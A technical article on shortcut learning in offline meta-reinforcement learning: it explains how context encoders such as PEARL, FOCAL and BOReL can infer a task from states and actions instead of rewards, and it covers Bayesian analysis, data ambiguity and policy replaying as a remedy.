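# Shortcut learning in context-conditioned policies: inferring the task from behaviour instead of reward

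## How a policy works out its task from recent experience

Shortcut learning in context-conditioned policies is a failure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. A context-conditioned policy serves many tasks and isn't told which one it faces, so it has to infer the task from a sample of recent experience. Even when the rewards in that sample define the task, training can produce a policy that infers the task from the states and actions alone. When the states and actions suggest the wrong task, the policy pursues the wrong goal.

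Conventional reinforcement learning methods learn a separate policy for every task, and each may need millions of interactions with the environment (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019, *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*). Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains on a family of related tasks, so that a new one can be learned from little experience. Some of its methods adapt by updating the network's weights on the new task, whereas a context-conditioned policy keeps its weights fixed and adapts through its inputs.

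### Tasks, returns and contexts

In this literature, a task is a Markov decision process, written M = (S, A, T, R, ρ₀, γ, H). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) gives the reward for taking that action in that state. Episodes begin in a state drawn from ρ₀ and last H steps. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

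A policy π is a rule, here a neural network, for choosing an action in each state. Its return over an episode is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The policy is trained to maximise expected return. Tasks in one family share the same states and actions and differ only in the reward function, the transition function or both.

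A transition (s, a, r, s′) records the state, action, reward and next state for one step of experience. A context c is a collection of transitions from a single task. The context encoder q(z | c) is a network that turns the context into a task representation z, a short vector. The policy π(a | s, z) then chooses an action based on the current state and z. If z identifies the task well enough, the remaining problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with z added to the state.

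### Cheetahs, ants and humanoids

Most of the experiments use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a few task families recur.

- HalfCheetah-Dir: a two-legged running robot must move forward or backward, so the family has just two tasks. Some papers name it Half-Cheetah-Fwd-Back.
- Ant-Dir: a four-legged robot must run in a target direction on a plane. The name is not stable, and some papers use it for a forward-or-backward version with two tasks.
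- HumanoidDir: a humanoid robot must run in a target direction.
- HalfCheetah-Vel: the cheetah must run forward at a target speed.

Li, Vuong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning*, write the reward for the humanoid direction tasks as

r = b + α (v · d) − control cost − impact cost

where v is the robot's velocity, d the target direction, α a weight and b a constant bonus for staying upright. The two costs penalise violent movements and tend to be very small. Stripped to its core, then, the reward in a direction task is velocity along the target direction minus control costs. The state does not include d.

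Suppose the cheetah moves forward at speed 2. The velocity term is +2α if the task is to run forward and −2α if the task is to run backward, while the state, action and next state are the same in both cases. Only the reward distinguishes the two tasks, and one reward is enough if the robot is moving. If the target can lie in any direction, the product v · d determines the angle between the velocity and the target but not which side the target is on. This leaves two candidate directions, and the reward from a second transition with a different heading identifies the correct one.

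A benchmark of this kind is useful only if the policy needs to know its task. Earlier versions of HumanoidDir set b to 5 and α to 0.25, so a robot could earn a bonus of 5 by standing still, and running at speed 2 in the right direction added only 0.5. Li and colleagues trained a policy on a single direction and tested it on others, where it scored 993, against 988 for policies trained separately on each direction. Li and colleagues then raised α to 1.25, after which the trained robots did run, and called the new version HumanoidDir-M.

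### From context to action

The same paper's method, MBML, starts an unfamiliar Ant-Dir task with no context, so it draws z, a vector of 20 numbers, at random from a standard Gaussian distribution. The ant runs one episode of 200 steps with that z. The transitions from that episode become the context. The encoder maps them to a mean and a variance for each of the 20 numbers, and the system draws a new z from the resulting distribution.

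At each state s, one network takes s and z and proposes ten candidate actions for the ant, and a second makes a small correction to each. A third network estimates the return that each corrected action would bring if z were right, and the ant executes the action with the highest estimate. The system keeps the same z until the episode ends, then adds the new transitions to the context and draws a new z.

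The policy gets all its information about the target direction from those 20 numbers. If z corresponds to north-east, the ant runs north-east at full speed, even if it receives poor rewards along the way. Those rewards can change its behaviour only once the encoder next processes them, and only if the encoder's output depends on rewards.

### Sets, beliefs and prompts

Designs differ mainly in how they get from the context to z. PEARL, the method of Rakelly and colleagues, treats the context as an unordered set. The justification is the Markov property: to identify a task it is enough to have a pile of transitions, whatever order they came in. The encoder processes each transition separately and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z for it, with mean μₙ and variance σₙ². PEARL then multiplies the N distributions together, which gives another Gaussian:

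1/σ² = Σ 1/σₙ²  and  μ = σ² Σ μₙ/σₙ²

Transitions with a small variance therefore influence the result most, and the spread shrinks as evidence accumulates. Training adjusts the encoder so that a second network, the critic, can predict returns accurately from z. A penalty discourages z from carrying more information about the context than it needs. In a new task, PEARL samples a z, acts for an episode as though it were correct, and then revises its estimate of z. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PEARL as the landmark algorithm of its type and a frequent benchmark for others.

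Li, Yang and Luo (2020) use a simpler set encoder in *FOCAL*, which averages the outputs for the individual transitions and omits the variance. They argue that the encoder does not need to represent uncertainty in a deterministic environment where, at any given state and action, different tasks always produce a different reward or next state. A single transition would then identify the task. The forward-and-backward tasks nearly meet this condition, but fail it when the robot stands still. Ant-Dir with free directions does not quite meet it, because of the two candidate directions described above.

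Recurrent designs process experience in order. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) has no separate encoder. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from step to step. At each step the network receives the latest state, action and reward, plus a flag for the end of an episode, and outputs the next action. The hidden state persists across episodes while the task stays the same and resets when the task changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the weights slowly to maximise reward over the whole run of episodes, while the network adapts quickly to each task through its hidden state, which serves as z.

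*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) makes the belief explicit. At every step, a recurrent encoder outputs the mean and variance of a distribution over z. The policy receives both, so its action can depend on how much uncertainty remains, whereas PEARL's policy receives only a single sample of z. During training, a decoder predicts past and future states and rewards from z, which pushes the encoder towards a z that describes the environment. The decoder is not used at test time. Without the decoder and its training objective, VariBAD reduces to RL². On the two-task versions of the cheetah and ant direction tasks, VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to perform well only from the third.

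What VariBAD approximates is Bayes' rule. If b is the belief over tasks and h the history so far, including the latest action, then after each step

new b(task) ∝ P(next state, reward | h, task) × b(task)

Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that searches a five-by-five grid for a hidden goal. The robot rules out each cell that yields no goal reward, and once it finds the goal, its belief puts all the probability on that cell. The rule takes the robot's action as given. An agent that picks its own actions without knowing the task learns nothing about the task from the choices themselves, only from how the environment responds.

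Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, allow a third approach. Prompt-DT, introduced by Xu, Shen and colleagues in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (2022), puts a few short pieces of recorded behaviour before the robot's own recent history and has the transformer output the next action. Each step of the prompt holds a state, an action and the reward-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The transformer is trained to imitate recorded actions. It has no separate context encoder because its internal activity plays the role of z. Prompts contain at most 15 steps in all, which Xu, Shen and colleagues intend to be enough to identify the task but too little to copy a solution from.

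### Who collects the context

In their original form, PEARL, RL² and VariBAD all train online. The policy acts in the training tasks, and its own experience supplies the contexts. The policy also collects its own contexts at test time, so training and test contexts are alike. PEARL draws contexts only from recently collected data because old experience differs from what the current policy would gather, even though it trains its critic and policy on everything it has stored. When Rakelly and colleagues drew contexts from all the stored data instead, performance fell significantly.

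In offline meta-reinforcement learning, the policy trains on a fixed recording for each task and has no further contact with the environment. This suits robotics, healthcare and other fields where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The policy that produced a task's recording is called its behaviour policy. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) describes the typical case, in which N conventional agents each learn one of N tasks and their training logs become the data. The Ant-Dir recordings used for MBML cover ten training tasks with 200,000 transitions each, all collected while agents were learning that task. During training, a context is therefore a sample from one of these logs rather than from the policy's own experience.

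At test time, a policy called the exploration policy must collect context from the new task. The choice of this policy varies considerably between papers.

| Method | Source of contexts in training | Source of the context at test |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL, RL², VariBAD (online) | The policy under training | The same policy |
| MBML | An agent learning the same task | The trained policy, starting from a random z |
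| BOReL, from Dorfman and colleagues | Logs of agents learning each task | The trained policy, with a belief that changes at every step |
| FOCAL | Saved stages of an agent trained on the same task | A recording from the new task, made in advance |
| Prompt-DT | Part of each task's recording | A person or a behaviour policy |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) run a harder test in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. When they train on Ant-Dir, the context for each task comes from behaviour policies trained for that task's direction. At test time, policies trained for other directions collect the context. A context is matched if it comes from a policy trained for the task itself, and mismatched otherwise. The rewards in a mismatched context are still correct for the task. If the target is east and the ant runs west, the context contains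 westward states and actions, but its low rewards indicate that the target is east.

The same paper divides each transition into a behaviour-related part, the state and action, and a task-related part, the reward and next state. In the direction tasks, where the physics never changes, only the reward differs between tasks for a given state and action. A perfect Bayesian would therefore infer the task from the reward. A trained encoder need not, because it receives all four entries and is trained only to make z useful on the training data. Policies trained on recordings sometimes run the wrong way, which raises the question of which parts of the context the encoder uses.

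## How a policy learns to read behaviour instead of reward

Li, Vuong and colleagues illustrate the failure with an agent that must walk from the origin to a goal. Each of the two training tasks has its own goal and a recording of an agent walking to it. The transitions in the two recordings do not overlap, so an encoder can learn to output "task 1" for transitions from the first and "task 2" for transitions from the second, regardless of the rewards. At test time, the agent faces task 1 without being told which task it is, and starts by moving at random. If most of its steps fall in the area that the second recording covers, the encoder outputs "task 2" and the agent walks to the wrong goal.

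The example grew out of work by Li, Vuong and colleagues, who had trained a separate policy for each task, with good results. They then trained a single context-conditioned policy to reproduce all of these policies. Its training loss fell as it should, but it performed poorly and often ran the wrong way in the direction tasks. It did so poorly even on the training tasks that unfamiliar tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The contexts were new, however, because the policy now had to collect them itself. The researchers concluded that the encoder had learnt P(Z | S, A), the probability of each task given the states and actions in the context. It should have learnt P(Z | S, A, R), which also depends on the rewards.

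### Two losses that can do without rewards

Their training procedure has two phases. First, an offline algorithm named BCQ learns each task separately from its recording. For task i it produces a value function Qᵢ(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s. In the second phase, known as distillation, one network Q_D(s, a, z) learns to reproduce all of these value functions. The loss for task i is the average of

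(Qᵢ(s, a) − Q_D(s, a, zᵢ))² + β KL(q(z | cᵢ) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term is the error in reproducing Qᵢ. The second, weighted by β, penalises the encoder when its distribution over z differs from a standard Gaussian. The procedure also distils the networks that propose and correct actions, but only the loss above trains the encoder.

The pair (s, a) and the context cᵢ both come from the recording of task i, so Q_D needs z only to identify which value function to reproduce. If the recordings cover separate areas, the states and actions in the context are enough to identify it, and an encoder that also used the rewards could not make the error any smaller. With no overlap, Q_D could even reproduce the right value function without z, since (s, a) itself identifies the recording. Li, Vuong and colleagues make the general point that if training can minimise the loss without the rewards, nothing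 guarantees that the encoder will use them.

FOCAL trains its encoder quite differently and runs into the same problem. Li, Yang and Luo keep the encoder's training apart from the policy's and give the encoder a clustering loss. For two contexts with representations zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

- ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² if they come from the same recording
- β / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ⁿ + ε) if they come from different recordings

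β is again a weight, n sets how quickly the repulsion fades with distance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss pulls contexts from the same recording together and pushes contexts from different recordings apart. Its only supervision is the label identifying which recording each context came from.

Suppose z is a single number between −1 and 1, and there are two recordings of a cheetah, one running forward and one running backward. An encoder could output almost 1 when the average velocity is positive and almost −1 when it is negative. Contexts from the same recording would then get the same z, so their loss would be zero. Contexts from different recordings would get values almost 2 apart, the maximum distance. With β = 1, n = 2 and ε = 0.1, the loss for such a pair is 1/4.1, or about 0.24. FOCAL assumes that any single transition identifies the task, which ensures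 that another encoder could work out the direction from the rewards instead. That encoder would have exactly the same loss, so minimising the loss does not favour it over the first.

Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, make this criticism of FOCAL directly. The distribution of a context depends jointly on the task and on the behaviour policy, and an encoder that only has to name the recording can use either. Li, Zhang and colleagues express the same thing in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They write X for the context, X_b for its states and actions, and X_t for its rewards and next states. Minimising the FOCAL loss then amounts, up to a constant, to maximising

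I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

The first term on the right is the information z carries about rewards and next states beyond what the states and actions already provide. The second is the information z carries about the states and actions. Increasing either term lowers the loss, so an encoder can lower it by increasing the second alone. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar objection to the many methods that rely solely on contrastive losses, a family that includes FOCAL's.

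Li, Yang and Luo began with recordings of expert agents and found that, for some robots, more varied recordings produced a better policy. They suspected that the expert recordings overlapped too little, which let the encoder infer the task from states and actions instead of reward. They also varied the recordings in a navigation task where a point robot earns reward only near its goal.

| Training recordings | Test context | Average return |
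|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 8.16 |
| Expert | Random | 4.43 |
| Medium | Medium | 8.44 |
| Medium | Random | 6.76 |

Random contexts should lower returns somewhat, because a robot that moves at random seldom gets near the goal and so collects few informative rewards. But the system trained on medium-quality recordings still reached 6.76 with random contexts, so those contexts evidently held more information about the task than the expert-trained system extracted. The two systems also have different policies, which makes the comparison a little less clear, though their returns with matching contexts are close.

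### The posterior in the training data

Behaviour attracts the encoder because, in the training data, it is perfectly good evidence. Let π_M(a | s) be the behaviour policy for task M, and let R_M(r | s, a) now stand for the probability of reward r, so that rewards may be noisy. The probability that task M produces a context of consecutive steps is

p(c | M) = ρ₀(s₀) ∏ π_M(aₜ | sₜ) · T_M(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · R_M(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

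where the product runs over the steps. Bayes' rule multiplies this by p(M), the prior probability of the task. The starting distribution ρ₀ is the same for every task and drops out:

p(M | c) ∝ p(M) ∏ π_M(aₜ | sₜ) · T_M(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · R_M(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

No encoder can predict the task of a training context better than this posterior, which includes the behaviour policy. PEARL and FOCAL use an unordered sample of transitions, in which case the frequency of the pair (s, a) in the recording of task M replaces π_M(a | s). States themselves then also provide evidence about the task. For example, if only the eastbound ant ever gets far to the east, a position far to the east indicates the eastward task.

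At test time the exploration policy chooses the actions. It does not know the task, so its choice can depend only on the history hₜ of what it has seen so far. Replacing π_M(aₜ | sₜ) with π_e(aₜ | hₜ) puts the same factor into the probability for every task. That factor cancels, which leaves

p(M | c) ∝ p(M) ∏ T_M(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · R_M(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

VariBAD aims for this belief update, and Dorfman and colleagues want to learn it from recordings. An encoder that has learnt the training posterior still multiplies by π_M, as though an expert in one of the tasks had chosen the actions. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, also trace unreliable encoders to this discrepancy between training contexts, which come from task-dependent behaviour policies, and test contexts, which come from the agent's own exploration.

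*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee et al., 2023) identifies when training data are free of this problem. Lee and colleagues study the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best action in a task from a context of earlier experience. They call contexts compliant if each action is independent of the task given the current state and the preceding data. They prove that all compliant methods of collecting contexts lead to the same trained model, provided that these methods can produce the same contexts and that the model fits its training distribution exactly. Contexts collected by experts are not compliant because experts act on knowledge of the task that the context does not contain.

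Training logs are a borderline case. An agent that learns from scratch bases its actions on its own past experience, so its complete log, from the first step, is compliant. A short excerpt from late in the log usually isn't, because by then the agent's actions reflect what it learnt about the task from experience outside the excerpt. Dorfman and colleagues train on recorded trajectories, and their justification likewise assumes that the trajectories in every task came from the same fixed rule for choosing actions based on history, which isn't true of agents that have each mastered a different task.

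### Ten steps to the right

An invented example shows how far the two posteriors can diverge. A robot on a line can step left or right, and its task is equally likely to be "left" or "right". In the recordings, agents step towards their target 95% of the time, so a rightward step is 19 times as likely in a recording for "right" as in one for "left". Rewards are noisy. A step towards the target earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, a step away from it earns 1 with probability 0.2, and the reward is otherwise 0.

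The test task is "left". The exploration policy has no information about the task, and it takes ten steps to the right and earns nothing. Each missing reward is four times as likely under "left" as under "right". Taking the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats, lets us add the evidence from each step instead of multiplying these ratios.

| Evidence | Odds per step | Total over ten steps | Task favoured |
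|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 19 to 1 | 10 × ln 19 = 29.4 nats | Right |
| Rewards | 4 to 1 | 10 × ln 4 = 13.9 nats | Left |

The training posterior favours "right" by 15.6 nats, or odds of nearly 6 million to 1. The correct posterior leaves out the first row and favours "left" by about a million to 1. Ten failures in a row are also unusually strong evidence for "left". With the expected two chance rewards among the ten steps, the rewards would contribute only 8.3 nats. A longer context makes the error worse, because each further unrewarded step to the right adds 1.6 nats in favour of the wrong task.

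An ideal Bayesian trained on these recordings would thus choose "right" even after giving every reward its proper weight. It would have learnt P(Z | S, A, R) exactly as the training data define it. Li, Vuong and colleagues distinguish encoders that depend on rewards from encoders that do not, but this distinction does not cover this case. When rewards are noisy, the evidence from actions can outweigh the evidence from rewards even in an encoder that depends on both.

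The simulated running tasks are different because their rewards contain no noise. Once a moving cheetah has received a single reward, the probability of the context under one of the two tasks is zero, and no amount of evidence from the actions can make that task plausible again. An ideal Bayesian observer that knew both reward functions would identify the task after one step, so a network that runs the wrong way after seeing such a reward has failed to use decisive evidence. The recordings may not reveal both reward functions, however, since the forward recording may never show what running backward would have earned.

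This neglect is a failure of learning. Velocity and reward both separate the training tasks perfectly, so an encoder that has learned to use velocity gains almost nothing more by using the rewards. Better optimisation or a different architecture might in principle lead to the other solution. Neither would help in the noisy example, where the learner has already fitted the training distribution and only different data or a different objective can change what it infers. One could tell the two failures apart by holding the states and actions in a context fixed and changing the rewards. The Bayesian's odds would shift by a calculable amount, whereas the output of an encoder that neglects rewards would not change.

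Real networks need not match either description exactly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested DPT and two variants on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown average payoffs. If a model were sampling from a Bayesian posterior in these problems, its action probabilities would not depend on the order of its past experiences, but those of all three models consistently did. The two variants, which also predict rewards, failed a second test, in which a model's action probabilities should stay the same on average as it extends the context with its own predictions. These failures occurred even where the models' decisions were close to those of Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws a hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. The training posterior is therefore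 best treated as a description of what training favours, which trained encoders approximate with varying accuracy.

### How a guess confirms itself

In the two-goal example, the first steps were random, so which recording they resembled was a matter of chance. PEARL instead acts on a randomly drawn z throughout its first episode, so the actions in the first context come from a policy that has learnt to behave like an expert for the guessed task.

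If the robot on the line first draws a z that means "right" when the task is "left", the policy imitates the recordings and steps right 95% of the time. On average, each step adds 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65 nats of evidence for "right" from behaviour and 0.6 × ln 4 = 0.83 nats for "left" from rewards. The wrong guess therefore gains a net 1.8 nats per step, even though it was random. The encoder infers "right", so the policy goes right again in the next episode, which adds more evidence for "right" to the context. If the first draw had meant "left", the same process would have confirmed "left", and the policy would have appeared to work. Over many trials, it would go the correct way about half the time, no more often than the initial guess. Online training corrects the encoder by adding these mistaken episodes to the training data, but this can't happen when the policy is trained only on fixed recordings.

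*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses the same loop in sequence models, which learn to predict what comes next in recorded behaviour and can then act by following their own predictions. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns the joint distribution of choices and outcomes. The model can correctly infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. But when the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and applies the same inference to its own pick. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

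Ortega and colleagues compare two posteriors over the hidden configuration θ, given an action a and an outcome o:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a), from causal inference, marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the model set it without access to θ. An intervention is evidence about its effects but not about its causes, so the factor P(a | θ) disappears. This factor plays the same role as π_M in the training posterior for contexts.

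Their second example is a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An imperfect expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model of this expert pulls arm 3, gets nothing, and counts its own pull as evidence. Compared with any rival arm, the pull counts 6 to 1 in favour of arm 3 being the best and the failure counts 3 to 1 against it, so the odds on arm 3 double even though it paid nothing. In one run of twenty rounds, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five rewards, though arm 1 was the best. The model settled on arm 1 in only one of the three runs where it counted its own actions as evidence, and in all three of the runs where it treated them as interventions. Six runs are only a demonstration, but the doubling follows from the probabilities.

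According to Ortega and colleagues, this bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it trains on. It therefore belongs with the noisy-reward example rather than with the network that neglects decisive rewards. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) cites the bias as one reason a model can predict a capable expert well but still make a much less capable agent.

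A context encoder can go wrong in more situations than these sequence models can. It misreads any context whose collector did not know the task, whether the actions came from the policy itself, a random policy or an expert in another task. Ortega and colleagues could remove the bias from sequence models by having an expert who knew the task supply, at every step, the action it would have taken in the model's place. They regarded the problem as open when only recordings were available, because the data did not include the hidden cause of the expert's actions. Offline meta-reinforcement learning has an advantage here, because its data usually include a label that shows which transitions belong to the same task. The label doesn't remove the correlation between task and behaviour, but with it the designer knows where to look.

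### When the shortcut does no harm

Li, Vuong and colleagues point out that the wrong dependency does not appear in policies that play several Atari games. Each game looks different, so a policy can identify the game from the screen instead of from rewards and still play well. Good and bad players produce different frames, but the frames all come from the same game. In the derivation, a state from one game has zero probability in every other game under any behaviour policy. Ortega and colleagues make the same exception for observations rich enough to identify the task.

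States can also be legitimate evidence when tasks differ in their dynamics or starting positions. If one robot has heavier legs than another, the same policy will lead them through different states. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore draw a weak causal link from the task to states and actions, in addition to the strong link from the task to rewards and next states. An encoder that discarded everything about the states would lose some real evidence about the task along with the misleading part.

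Behaviour is also valid evidence when the person or program that collects the test context knows the task. Ten steps to the right by an expert in the test task really would provide 29.4 nats of evidence. Lee and colleagues trained one version of DPT on five-armed bandit contexts with extra pulls of the best arm, so how often an arm was pulled was evidence of its quality. On new contexts with a similar expert bias, this version did better than the original DPT, which continued to behave like Thompson sampling.

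FOCAL's main benchmark results come from conditions of this kind. The test contexts are recordings of agents that trained on the test task, and Li, Yang and Luo matched their quality to that of the training recordings because the method was sensitive to differences. An encoder that reads only states and actions can earn a high return under these conditions, so we cannot tell from the return alone whether the encoder uses rewards.

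## When the data cannot tell the tasks apart

An encoder can learn what rewards mean only if the recordings show how rewards differ between tasks, and some recordings don't. Suppose that in one recording an agent walks to a blue circle and collects a reward there, and in another an agent does the same at a yellow circle. The recordings could come from two tasks with one reward site each, but a single task with rewards at both circles would have produced the same data if two different policies had acted in it. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar use this example in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the published version of their BOReL paper, to introduce a problem they call MDP ambiguity.

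The number of tasks matters when a robot in a new task reaches the blue circle and gets no reward. If there are two tasks, the reward must be at the yellow circle, but if there is only one, this outcome is impossible. Neither recording contains an unrewarded visit to a circle, so training never corrects whatever a network infers from such a visit. Labels that show which recording belongs to which task don't solve this, because they don't show what reward the robot would have received at the yellow circle in the first task.

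If expert recordings of the forward and backward cheetah tasks never show a cheetah moving the wrong way, a single task that rewards speed in either direction explains both sets of recordings.

*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem to a single state with v actions and v tasks. Task i gives a reward of 1 for action i and 0 for the others. The data for each task come from an expert, so every action in the pooled data has a reward of 1. In a new task drawn at random, a given action is rewarded with probability only 1/v. Someone relying on the pooled data would predict a total reward of v over v attempts. The best possible strategy is to try the actions one by one and then repeat the one that was rewarded, which gives an average total of (v + 1)/2. With ten tasks, the predicted total is 10 and the best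 achievable average is 5.5.

### The definition

Let P(s, a, r, s′ | R, T, π) be the distribution of transitions when policy π acts in a task with reward function R and transition function T. The recordings come from N tasks with functions Rᵢ and Tᵢ and behaviour policies πᵢ, and 𝓜 is the set of tasks that the learner considers possible. The data are ambiguous if, for some pair of different tasks i and j, 𝓜 contains a single task (R, T) and there are two policies π and π′ such that

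P(s, a, r, s′ | Rᵢ, Tᵢ, πᵢ) = P(s, a, r, s′ | R, T, π)

P(s, a, r, s′ | Rⱼ, Tⱼ, πⱼ) = P(s, a, r, s′ | R, T, π′)

In words, one task could have produced both recordings. If no pair of tasks meets this condition, the data are identifiable.

The definition compares entire distributions, as though the recordings were infinitely long, so collecting more data from the same behaviour policies cannot make ambiguous tasks identifiable. The definition also depends on 𝓜, so prior knowledge can resolve an ambiguity. A designer who knew that every task had exactly one reward site could exclude the task with two, which would make the recordings of the blue and yellow circles identifiable. Dorfman and colleagues avoid such restrictions because they want a condition that suits neural networks, which can represent almost any task.

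### When one shared pair is enough

A state-action pair is identifying for tasks i and j if the tasks give it different rewards or different transition probabilities. It overlaps if it has a positive probability of appearing in both recordings. By Proposition 2, the data are identifiable if every two tasks have an identifying pair that overlaps, whatever 𝓜 contains.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a pair (s, a) appears in both recordings, and task i gives it a reward of 1 while task j gives it 0. If a single task had produced both recordings, it would have to give (s, a) a reward of 1 to match the first and 0 to match the second, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to transition probabilities.

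The condition in Proposition 2 is sufficient, and it is also necessary when 𝓜 contains every conceivable task. If two tasks have no overlapping identifying pair, we can construct a merged task that copies task i on every pair in the first recording and task j on every pair in the second. The copies never conflict, because the two tasks agree on every pair that both recordings contain. In the merged task, each behaviour policy would reproduce its own recording exactly. The two-goal recordings of Li, Vuong and colleagues do not overlap at all, so they are ambiguous unless the learner has some reason to rule out a task with both goals.

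If the environments are deterministic and one merged task fits all the recordings, the states and actions determine every reward and next state. The reward term I(Z; X_t | X_b) in the analysis by Li, Zhang and colleagues is then zero for any encoder, so FOCAL can separate the recordings only by behaviour. In the same analysis, BOReL's objective targets the reward term, because its decoder must predict rewards from z together with the state and action. When one merged task fits the data, the decoder can predict rewards from the state and action alone, so training does not require the encoder to represent the task.

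Yuan and Lu saw a network learn something very like a merged task. They trained a generative model on all the recordings from a navigation problem to produce, for any state and action, the range of outcomes that different tasks might give. The recorded agents had moved in different directions, and the model predicted only the outcome from the task whose agent had visited that state.

Ambiguity is thus most likely when tasks differ in only a few places and each expert visits only its own. Sparse rewards have this effect because a robot receives them only near its goal. Qian and colleagues list sparse rewards and incomplete coverage of states and actions among the conditions that make task inference less reliable. Dynamics can cause the same problem, for example when robots must insert a peg into a hole whose position varies. Ambiguity is much less likely when the difference shows at nearly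 every step. If walking robots differ in body shape, the shape affects almost every transition, and all the robots pass through similar states because they all have to walk forward.

The data can be ambiguous even if every expert in the recordings found its reward, because no expert visited the other sites. This differs from the familiar problem of agents seldom finding sparse rewards. It does not arise in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where there is only one task. In online meta-reinforcement learning, the policy can visit the other sites during training and find out whether they give reward.

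### Policy replaying

Dorfman and colleagues propose preventing ambiguity during data collection, using a procedure called policy replaying. For each task, the designer repeatedly picks one of the N behaviour policies at random and records an episode with it. The data then include episodes in which the agent that learnt to reach the yellow circle walks there in the blue task and receives no reward. After policy replaying, the data for every task come from the same mixture of policies, π_r.

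By Proposition 3, replaying makes the data identifiable if, for any two tasks i and j, the original policy πᵢ has some chance, in its own task, of reaching a pair that is identifying for the two. This requirement is modest, since policies that never enter either circle would not help under any scheme.

The mixture includes πᵢ, so it sometimes reaches the identifying pair in task i. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, task j has the same dynamics and starting positions, so the mixture reaches the pair equally often there. The pair therefore appears in both tasks' data, and the result follows from Proposition 2.

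If the dynamics differ, the robot may never reach that particular state-action pair in task j. But the mixture produces the same distribution of states and actions in both tasks until it reaches a pair whose transition probabilities differ. It reaches this second pair in both tasks, so the pair can be used to tell them apart. Dorfman and colleagues prove this for finite sets of states and actions, episodes of limited length, and a starting distribution that all tasks share.

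Replaying also addresses the misleading evidence from behaviour. Every task now has the same mixture of policies, so the probability of the chosen actions cancels out of the training posterior. Dorfman and colleagues compare their approach to randomised controlled trials, which are also designed around a known limit on what data can reveal. Random assignment in a trial breaks the link between patient and treatment, much as replaying breaks the link between task and policy.

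Replaying requires someone to run every trained policy on every task, which is impossible if only old recordings are available. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known, relabelling achieves the same thing without new recordings. Replaying has not become standard practice. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a separate expert to record each task, and cites FOCAL and three other methods for this convention. However, it stores episodes from up to 19 stages of each agent's training, and the less skilled early stages may provide some overlap.

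### Seven domains, sorted in advance

BOReL adapts VariBAD to recordings. It trains the recurrent encoder and its decoder on them, then runs the encoder over every trajectory and attaches the resulting belief to each state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use these extended states to learn how to act under uncertainty.

Dorfman and colleagues tested it on seven families of tasks, which they sorted in advance by whether experts in different tasks would visit the same identifying states. They then trained BOReL with and without their remedy, which was relabelling for the five families whose tasks differ in reward and replaying for the two whose tasks differ in dynamics. They scored each version by its average reward in the first episodes of an unseen task, usually the first two.

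| Domain | What differs between tasks | Identifying states overlap | Result without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Goal cell in a 5 × 5 grid | No | Poor |
| Semi-circle | Goal of a point robot on a semi-circle | No | Poor |
| Ant-Semi-circle | Goal of an ant on a semi-circle | No | Poor |
| Escape-Room | Position of the only opening in a round room | No | Poor |
| HalfCheetah-Vel | Target speed | Yes | Little change |
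| Reacher-Image | Target of a robot arm that sees only images | Yes | Little change |
| Wind | Wind that pushes a point robot | Yes | Little change |

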